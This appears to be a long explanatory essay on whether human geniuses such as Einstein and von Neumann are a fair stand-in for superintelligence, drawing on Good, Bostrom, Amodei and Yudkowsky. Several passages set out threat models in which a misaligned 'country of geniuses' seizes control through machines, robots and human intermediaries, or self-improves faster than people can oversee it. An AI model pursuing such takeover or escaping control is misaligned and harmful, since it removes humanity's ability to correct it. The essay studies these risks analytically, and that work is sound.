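# Human geniuses as a stand-in for superintelligence

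## What superintelligence means and why people compare it to Einstein

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans across nearly all fields of thought. Writers mostly use the word for future AI systems, which they tend to compare to Albert Einstein, the mathematician John von Neumann, or a crowd of Nobel laureates. Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons are a sound guide to what a superintelligence could do and how dangerous it would be if its goals were wrong.

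In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

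In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition later writers often repeat. He listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify.

Both definitions use the best humans as the standard to exceed, but neither puts a number on "far" or "much". They set a minimum level of ability and no maximum. A machine somewhat better than von Neumann at everything might just qualify, and so would one as far beyond him as he was beyond a mouse.

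Good compared future machines to human geniuses. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and then, for "a further small percentage increase in cost", one at the level of "the baby Newton and better". This was guesswork (his guess for the date was 1978), but it assumes that the step from an ordinary child to Newton is small compared with the step from a lizard to a child, which people still dispute. In 1965 he used John Maynard Keynes to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. An earlier estimate had put Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good proposed a "megakeynes", a million times that, for the machine. He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the machine might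 also make the human race redundant.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which he called speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

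A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours would give it about four and a half years of unbroken work. At a million times normal speed, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom says a dropped teacup would seem to hang in the air for "several hours", though at ten thousand times normal speed a half-second fall would seem to last closer to an hour and a half. Thinking faster doesn't make the cup land sooner, which matters for any task where the fast mind has to wait for something outside itself.

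A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Bostrom's earlier definition, from 1998, was stricter. It excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

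PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, disputed the idea that more people means more Einsteins. Athens in the fourth century BC had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, including Aristotle. The world today may have a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that a scientific community can notice and absorb only a limited number of discoveries, however many people are making them. Another reader replied that Athens comes to mind only because Aristotle lived there. That is a fair objection, but it weakens the anecdotes more than the count. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, explained the decline differently. The first graphene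 experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each later experiment was harder because the easy ones had been done. On either explanation, 700,000 Einsteins would make considerably fewer than 700,000 times as many discoveries as one Einstein.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. It thinks at least as fast as a human and vastly better. Bostrom wrote that such a mind would surpass us by at least as much as we surpass chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. He argued that a lack of speed or numbers does not fully explain chimpanzees' limits. Something about the human brain lets people do things that chimpanzees cannot do even with intensive human training. *Superintelligence 5* points out that quality is harder to quantify than speed or numbers. A person who thinks ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, and ten people searching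 side by side will find it only a little sooner than one, but it is far from clear what searching with ten times the quality of mind would mean.

A famous genius helps people picture the first two forms of superintelligence, since they can imagine Einstein sped up or copied. The comparison doesn't help much with the third form, because every genius on record has thought with a human brain.

### The missing reference class

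A reference class is a set of known cases used to estimate an unknown one. Someone who wants to know how long a new railway will take to build can look up how long earlier railways took, though the answer depends on which railways they include. Superintelligence has no earlier cases, so anyone who wants to forecast its behaviour has to use a class of things that resemble it in some respect, and the forecast depends heavily on which class they choose.

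One possible comparison is the relation between humans and other animals. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, uses the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos. A forecaster who starts from this comparison will expect a superintelligence to have nearly total control over humanity. The FAQ itself raises the obvious objection that lions would tear apart a single human dropped among them without tools, and that human control over lions took a whole civilisation a long time to achieve. It answers that a superintelligence would arrive with our civilisation already there to exploit.

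Organisations are another possible stand-in for superintelligence, since companies and governments already do things that no individual can, and people live alongside them, though not without complaint. They are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* points out that if someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, the company responds only as fast as the nearest employee, and its intelligence helps only through procedures written months earlier. A forecaster who starts from organisations will expect superintelligence to be powerful, slow and open to regulation. But forecasters shouldn't expect a machine to share this slowness, which is part of what makes companies manageable.

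The essay *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* complains that people have a concrete notion of high human intelligence, "a genious, like Einstein" (the spelling is the original's), but no such notion of artificial superintelligence. It considers two examples that already exist and beat nearly everyone, financial markets and chess programs. It takes these from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has used markets and the chess program Stockfish to convey what it is like to defer to something that knows better. The essay rejects both as too narrow. A reader who has to generalise from Stockfish to every human activity is likely to laugh, or to see the program as just a tool, like a calculator.

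### Why Einstein and von Neumann

People compare superintelligence to human geniuses partly because geniuses are the highest known examples of general intelligence, so anyone describing something smarter has to start from them. Einstein is also a familiar example. Nearly every reader has heard of him and thinks he was very clever, even if they couldn't explain anything he did.

Von Neumann is less famous than Einstein but almost as popular among people who write about AI. He lived from 1903 to 1957 and contributed to quantum physics, logic, economics and the design of computers. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, knew both men and had known von Neumann since high school. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Wigner answered "He was" when the interviewer mentioned that some scientists called von Neumann a genius.

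Von Neumann stands out as an example because of the stories in which he thinks faster than other experts. *The Legend of John von Neumann* (Halmos, 1973) collects many of them. Paul Halmos, who had been von Neumann's assistant, warned that a good number of the stories are "undocumented and unverifiable". He witnessed one himself at a lecture on rings of operators, a branch of mathematics that von Neumann was developing. Von Neumann remarked that these objects can be finite or infinite, and discrete or continuous, then asked whether all four combinations really occur. Many people in the audience had been studying the subject with him for some time. They needed about two seconds to check each case and, with some fumbling, perhaps ten seconds to check all four. Von Neumann had said yes after two seconds and was two sentences into his next point before they caught up.

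The best-known story concerns a puzzle. Two cyclists start twenty miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until the wheels meet. How far does the fly travel? The slow method is to add up the legs of its journey. The fly and the oncoming cyclist close at 25 miles an hour, so the first leg takes 0.8 hours and covers 12 miles, by which time the cyclists are 4 miles apart. That is a fifth of the original gap, so each leg is a fifth as long as the one before:

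$$12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 1/5} = 15 \text{ miles.}$$

The quick method is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, in which time the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and the disappointed questioner supposed he had heard the trick before. Von Neumann, who had summed the series instead, replied, "What trick?" The story has better support than most, since Futility Closet (2020) links to a film in which Wigner tells it and says the physicist Max Born posed the puzzle.

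These stories suggest a gap even among experts, but they are weaker evidence about its size. In the lecture, von Neumann was about five times as fast as his audience, far short of Bostrom's ten thousand, on a subject he had taught them, and the audience did reach the answer. Halmos also quotes George Pólya, a distinguished mathematician himself, who called von Neumann "the only student I was ever afraid of", because when Pólya mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was apt to come up afterwards with the complete solution on a slip of paper. Speed alone may not explain that, since other mathematicians had presumably had more than an hour to try.

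Halmos also describes the first test of von Neumann's electronic computer. Someone gave both von Neumann and the computer a problem something like finding the smallest power of 2 whose fourth digit from the right is 7. (The answer is the twenty-first power, 2,097,152.) Von Neumann finished first. In 1973, Halmos remarked that a computer of that time would need a fraction of a second.

### Three questions inside one comparison

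The *Superintelligence FAQ* uses a kind of calculation common in this debate. If an AI as clever as Einstein made one revolutionary breakthrough every five years, it would make one about every week on a computer two hundred times faster. If hardware then improved another hundredfold, it would make one every few hours. The FAQ adds that a single Einstein at normal speed was enough to lay the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons, so anything a thousand times faster is cause for concern.

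The arithmetic is correct, but it combines answers to three different questions, and someone could accept any one of those answers and reject the others.

The calculation assumes a machine as smart as Einstein but faster, so it leaves out quality superintelligence, in which the machine would be smarter than the best humans. It also doesn't address how much smarter such a machine might be.

People who call an AI "as clever as Einstein" also assume that its abilities would come in the same combination as a person's, so that a system with Einstein's grasp of physics would have an adult's common sense and a rough idea of what people want. These abilities more or less go together in people, but they need not in a machine.

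The calculation assumes that breakthroughs depend only on thinking time. An editor had already questioned this in a note to Good's 1962 essay, suggesting that some problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research. Skill in theory also doesn't always carry over into practice. Von Neumann gave economics its mathematical theory of games, but according to Halmos he seldom played poker and usually lost when he did.

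How a superintelligence would behave is a separate question from how powerful it would be. The comparison to Einstein can mislead readers about its behavior without their noticing, because they picture a man with human motives. An AI could instead be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

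People hold four views on how well human geniuses represent superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that many fast geniuses are a good enough picture. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses" made up of millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and much faster than a person. Yudkowsky thinks geniuses are far too weak a picture, because he places Einstein only slightly above an ordinary person on a scale that extends far beyond both. A more sceptical group holds that genius brings little power over the world, whether in a person or a machine. And some researchers reject ranking AI and humans on a single scale, because AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

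## The view that millions of fast geniuses are a good enough picture

Amodei introduced the "country of geniuses" in October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a description of future AI precise enough to forecast from. He chose the term "powerful AI" over AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he thinks has picked up too much hype and science fiction. He gave powerful AI six properties.

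The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It has every interface a remote worker has, including video, mouse and keyboard, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, perhaps after extra training in different specialities.

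Speed was the least speculative part of this picture even in 2024, when Amodei noted that AI systems could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.

Amodei's picture mostly describes what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. Only the requirement to be smarter than a Nobel laureate concerns quality, and Amodei doesn't say how much smarter. He argues that this matters less than people think, because a country of geniuses would already be enough to transform science and threaten everyone else, and because factors other than intelligence would limit an even smarter mind.

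### What a national security adviser would see

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei used the same picture to think about danger. He asked what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about if a new country appeared around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants would all be much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and would take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes. Ten is a cautious figure, since he also wrote that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans.

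Fifty million minds at ten times human speed do 500 million years of genius-level thinking in one calendar year. Bostrom's MegaEarth had 700,000 Einsteins, so Amodei's country has about seventy times as many geniuses, before counting speed. At a hundred times human speed, the top of his 2024 range, the total would be 5 billion years. These totals apply only to work that the geniuses can divide up. At ten times human speed, a line of thought in which each step depends on the one before advances by only ten years in a year, however many geniuses there are.

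Amodei's adviser has five worries. The country might have hostile goals and the means to dominate the world (autonomy risks). If it follows instructions, terrorists could use some of its people as mercenaries (misuse for destruction), or a dictator or rogue company that built it could use it to take over (misuse for seizing power). Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people (economic disruption). So much new technology might also destabilise societies unintentionally (indirect effects). Amodei thinks a competent official's report would probably call such a country the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

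Amodei warns that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien". An AI might conclude, for example, that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat all the other players, or that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. Nobody would expect 50 million Nobel laureates to think this way. But he also thinks that models learn a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing, so the comparison with people may partly hold for motives too.

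Amodei thinks that if the country of geniuses chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. The best counterargument he can find is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, design and build robots, or work through people, who often act on behalf of someone they have never met. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, also argues that AIs no smarter than people could take over if there were enough of them. The picture of geniuses is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether to be alarmed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei raised the population to 100 million and assigned 10 million to each of several jobs, including military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence analysis.

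### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output from one more unit of it, which depends on what else is available. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He proposes treating intelligence the same way. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much more gets done when the minds on a task become smarter and everything else stays fixed. If something else is scarce, a much smarter mind may get little more done than a smart one.

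Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Some processes in the outside world take a fixed time, such as the growth of cells, however clever the researcher is. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints, through legal requirements on clinical trials, for example, or through their reluctance to change habits. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

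Chaotic systems show how steeply returns can fall, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another ten days.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks it will increasingly find ways round most of them, though never round the laws of physics. A smart enough mind can build a bigger particle accelerator, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help to improve the clinical trial system. Constraints from people only hold back an AI that respects them. He writes that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get results, and that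 with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

This puts him between two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within seconds or days. He objects that even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that a shortage of data or social resistance already limits progress so much that smarter minds would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, although he doesn't think they fully hold the view. He replies that hundreds of problems in science and society come to mind on which many very clever people working together would make progress far faster, particularly if they could act as well as analyse.

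Amodei applied this reasoning to minds above genius level in a 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, at least on some problems in biology, because at some point anyone has to try things out and get medicines past regulators. He accepted that greater intelligence keeps helping in chess and Go up to an extremely high level, but said the real world has a lot of limiters. He allowed that AI might go above genius level, but thought talk of using a moon's worth of computing to make an AI god was a little sensationalistic and beside the point.

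### How much faster thinking shortens a project

Waiting can limit how much a fast mind speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. A mind ten times as fast would do the thinking in about eighteen days but still wait six months. Even an infinitely fast mind could only halve the project's length.

In general, let f be the share of the original time that goes on thinking and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. The thinking shrinks from f to f/s, the waiting stays at 1 − f, and the whole project goes faster by a factor of

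$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It gives these speed-ups for a whole project:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

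When half the time a task takes is spent waiting, a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person already gets within about 1% of the maximum possible speedup. A Machine God that differed from Amodei's geniuses only in speed would finish such work almost no sooner than they would.

But the formula assumes that the faster mind runs the same experiments as the slower one, and a better mind might need fewer. Suppose it learned as much from one experiment as people learn from five. In the project that is half thinking and half waiting, the wait would drop from six months to about five weeks. At a hundred times human speed, the whole project would then go about nine and a half times as fast, instead of twice. Improving the quality of thought can therefore help a great deal even after further increases in speed have stopped helping.

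How much this matters depends on how many experiments a very good mind could skip. Amodei accepts that AI may design experiments better and learn more from each one, but he thinks some rounds of experiments are unavoidable, because logic alone can't supply the results. Some of his critics reply that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so in principle a mind with enough computing power could calculate what people have to test. But those laws describe only how things change, not what is there to begin with, so someone who knew all of physics would still have to find out what a dog is. Many facts about living things are like that. A superintelligence would have to learn some of them by experiment, though perhaps far fewer than human biologists would, and nobody knows how many.

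### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, who started his career as a biologist, uses biology to put numbers on his argument. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often tools or techniques with many uses, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

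By the formula, minds a hundred times as fast as ours could speed up a project tenfold by fast thinking alone only if thinking took up at least 91% of its present length. This seems unlikely in a field where animal experiments can take months and human ones years. Amodei relies instead on running many projects at once. He thinks that many of the big discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so different groups of AIs could pursue them side by side, with each group waiting only for its own experiments. But the groups would all need laboratories, animals, and human staff or lab robots at the same time. The AIs can direct the staff and robots, but someone has to supply them, and a shortage seems likely to limit how many projects can run at once.

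He gives three reasons for thinking that talent is what biology lacks. A tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects are also often scrappy ones that nobody had thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

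These are reasonable signs of a shortage of talent, but they have other explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery may find it easier to get the money and staff for another. Amodei himself says lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for many years. More geniuses wouldn't solve that problem unless they also had some control over funding.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about a hundred years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average pace. His reason is that experiments take a fixed time however many run in parallel. Three rounds of animal studies at four months each would take up all of a one-year plan but only a tenth of a ten-year plan.

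He makes a similar argument about clinical trials, blaming much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Drugs that work very well are approved faster, and the mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months. He thinks delays of about a year per drug would still allow radical progress within a decade. But in his June 2026 essay, he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and warned that without reform AI would jam the system with new candidates.

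This way of forecasting involves guesswork, but it lets people use existing trends to estimate what human scientists would achieve in another hundred years, whereas there are no past superintelligences to study. Cancer death rates, for example, have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, and another century at that rate would cut them by 87%. Amodei thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible. At the same rate, a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

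The trend is sometimes a poor guide. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei suggests that a compressed twenty-first century could double it again, to 150. As he acknowledges, the earlier gains came mostly from preventing premature deaths, often in childhood, while living to 150 would require slowing the ageing process. The method also can't predict anything that human science wouldn't have managed within the century, because it treats AI as a way of reaching sooner what people would have reached anyway.

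### Why AI would stop at genius level

*Machines of Loving Grace* covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and its AIs seem to remain only a little smarter than the smartest humans throughout. Soon after the essay came out, readers asked why a company that could build a model smarter than a Nobel laureate, and set a million copies of it to work on AI research, wouldn't have a much smarter model a few years later. Some also thought that Amodei accepted the physical bottlenecks too readily. Robots could speed up experiments, and better chips with far more energy could support many more minds. The AIs might also put many times more thought into a single problem than our whole civilisation has, and it is hard to be confident that they would find no way round any of the obstacles.

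Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote. He wrote that AI probably will help to create more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine, because marginal returns to intelligence decrease and other factors eventually limit progress. So he accepts that AI may pass genius level, but claims that this won't speed up science outside AI by very much.

Even if Amodei is right about science, the same may not be true of conflict. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of the "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world". He suggested that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A smarter biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, but a general only has to be better than an enemy who also has to wait for things. Amodei was comparing nations with and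 without powerful AI, or with older versions of it, so his example doesn't prove that the advantage keeps growing above genius level. But he gives no reason why it would stop there, so a superintelligence might have a similar advantage over a country of geniuses.

In April 2026, RobertM, a developer and administrator of the online forum LessWrong, went further and argued that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence. RobertM defines this belief as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would give much more power to steer the world, and that people can practically build it. RobertM reviewed Amodei's public statements since 2013 and found that they didn't sound like they came from someone who expects this. In particular, the achievements Amodei predicts for a country of geniuses seemed to RobertM much too modest for a superintelligence.

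Several commenters replied that a country of geniuses is a superintelligence. It roughly meets Bostrom's definition, which doesn't mention how much such a mind would change the world. On this reading, Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects it to have less impact than RobertM does. RobertM conceded that the post's definition didn't conclusively exclude Amodei's picture, but insisted that the definition wasn't meant to include it.

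Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word. One commenter suggested splitting the real disagreement into three questions: how intelligent a mind can become, how much the world limits what even a very intelligent mind can do, and how far a powerful AI would hold back from changing everything at once. They guessed that Amodei and RobertM differ mainly on the second. That fits Amodei's own words better than the idea that he agrees with the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks humans with their tools are already close to the upper bound of intelligence.

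Amodei's forecast is also partly about how quickly a well-behaved AI ought to change the world. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could perhaps go off to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. But he wants AI to improve human society, and he said there is a maximum rate at which that can happen humanely. In 2024 he had already said that the pace he was describing was probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. A misaligned AI would have no reason to keep to that pace.

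Amodei has also become more worried about AI improving itself. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He warned that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked. In November, he called for legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

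As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström said he found this absurdly short. He supposed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

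The footnote about decreasing returns could still be right, since models might improve very quickly while cell cultures grow and regulators review drugs at their usual speed. But if AI does build its successors this fast, newer models will replace the ones in the country of geniuses before 5 to 10 years have passed, and a forecast for that period has to account for them.

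## The view that Einstein sits far too low on the scale

Amodei doubts that minds far smarter than his geniuses would get much more done, at least on some problems. Yudkowsky thinks geniuses are barely smarter than everyone else, so a crowd of Einsteins gives little idea of what a superintelligence would be like. He argued this in a series of essays in May 2008, now hosted on the website Read the Sequences.

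*My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams. The first is a horizontal line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. People use this scale in everyday life because the only minds they deal with socially are human. On the second diagram, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, with the idiot right next to Einstein, and the line continues far to the right.

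Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed that some academics seem to use a different scale. Its evenly spaced steps are mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman (a person improved by technology) and Einstein. On this scale, a professor is as far above an average person as a chimpanzee is above a mouse.

Yudkowsky recounts that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the second diagram at a conference in 2006 and said it seemed wrong, because Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, since Hofstadter had been one of his childhood heroes and he had always imagined a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, on the right-hand side of the line.

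Several readers of the blog Overcoming Bias defended Hofstadter in 2008. One suggested that he wanted the solid part of the line to end at the cleverest thing known to exist, and the part beyond it to be dotted, as a projection. Others thought he was right, because Einstein could understand and solve many times more than the village idiot.

### One design for every human brain

Yudkowsky puts the idiot next to Einstein because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". He places the chimpanzee much further from either of them, and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two men was the genius. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the argument with more measures, including neuron counts and how much evolution each difference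 took.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had understated his point, since mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But this example weakens the argument, because if shared parts put Einstein close to a mouse, then two brains can be close in design and very far apart in ability. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't help much either, because a chimpanzee presumably couldn't tell Einstein from a superintelligence, and nobody would conclude that those two are close together.

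Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, proposed separate scales for how much design effort it takes to build a mind and for what the mind can accomplish. On the first scale, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is obviously much larger than any gap between humans. She found this less obvious on the second, especially when comparing absolute amounts rather than ratios.

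Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as his readers thought. One can put any distance between Einstein and the idiot by choosing a suitable scale, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum while the other did physics, a scale of accomplishments would put them far apart. This is a good reason to distrust simple counts of achievements, but it doesn't provide a better measure.

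Even if Hofstadter was right about Einstein's ability, Einstein may still be a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person, apparently without a brain even twice as large. So modest differences between brains can accompany very large differences in output, and a machine could differ from an average human brain by much more than von Neumann's did.

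But a few adjustments might bring large gains and the next few hardly any. Yudkowsky's evidence against this comes from human evolution. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, because a smaller brain could then do the same work. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. This suggests that better thinking kept bringing worthwhile gains as humans evolved, though he accepts that the gains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. The fossil record can't show what happens beyond human intelligence.

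People have also used the second diagram to predict that AI would pass from the idiot to Einstein very quickly. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the two, but that prediction is separate from his claim about how much room there is beyond Einstein.

### Einstein's fame and Einstein's ability

A week after describing the diagrams, Yudkowsky warned in *Einstein's Superpowers* against treating Einstein as a different kind of being. He thinks anyone who met Einstein in his youth would have seen just another very bright young man. In his view, people confuse social status with research potential, so they assume that Einstein's rare fame came from an equally rare inborn gift that would have been obvious even then. Hardly anyone would know Einstein's name today if he had chosen an unimportant problem, given up too early or lost the race to someone else.

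In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky guessed that about one person in a million has the raw intelligence to become a world-class genius, which meant at least six thousand potential Einsteins in 2008. For MegaEarth, Bostrom assumed one Newton or Einstein per ten billion people, a rate ten thousand times lower. Both figures could be right if only one potential Einstein in ten thousand achieves what Einstein did.

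He also imagined a virus that kills so many clever people that the IQ distribution shifts down by one standard deviation, about 15 points. He thinks the next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would have managed a McDonald's in our world, but there they would grow up as the bright children and be taught as such. People judge cleverness against their neighbours, so their awe of Einstein is weak evidence of how far above them he was.

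This also counts against calculations that multiply Einstein's discoveries by a computer's speed. If his success depended heavily on his problem, his persistence and his luck, then a machine with his raw intelligence wouldn't automatically repeat it. A machine might be better than people at choosing problems and sticking with them, but that would be a further ability, which the calculations don't include. Yudkowsky says it would be "going much too far" to claim that Einstein was ordinary.

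### Brains that evolved for other work

Yudkowsky's second argument is that human brains didn't evolve for science. People evolved to chase, spear and cook deer on the savanna, and then to argue for a larger share of the meat. He suspects the arguing took most of the brainpower. He compares Einstein's doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello.

His favourite example of bad design is that a brain with trillions of connections has to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers. In 2013, he added the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule and tend to get it wrong at first. He admitted that no single study shows the human mind to be badly designed, and that people get this impression from knowing the field for a long time.

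A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers better than any human, with far fewer parts than a brain, so for at least one kind of thinking the best humans are nowhere near the best possible. One reader objected that some people multiply large numbers easily and others learn tricks for it, but the calculator outperforms them too.

Bostrom offers an explanation that might apply more widely. Seeing a room in three dimensions takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. Textbook geometry feels hard because it requires general-purpose thinking. A machine with dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a big advantage over people in those fields. The size of that advantage is hard to guess, because business strategy may have no short, exact procedure like the one for multiplication.

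Yudkowsky also thinks people use their time badly. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science*, a teacher in an imagined future asks why twentieth-century physicists took thirty years over a problem in quantum theory. He supposes that an original thought takes five minutes and that a scientist is awake for sixteen hours a day:

$$\frac{30 \text{ days} \times 16 \text{ hours} \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{5 \text{ minutes}} = 5{,}760 \text{ insights a month.}$$

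A student asks whether anyone could work at that rate. The teacher says no, but no single problem needs 5,760 insights either. The figure is an upper limit on how many insights fit into a month. It leaves out the five-minute stretches that produce nothing, and the teacher has already assumed that the necessary experiments are done.

He gives five students 480 minutes each for homework. Together they can have 480 insights, but only 96 can follow one after another. Adding students wouldn't raise that limit, just as adding geniuses to Amodei's country wouldn't speed up a single line of thought.

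### How much evidence people waste

The third argument is that even the best scientists learn very little from what they see. Yudkowsky makes this argument in another story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

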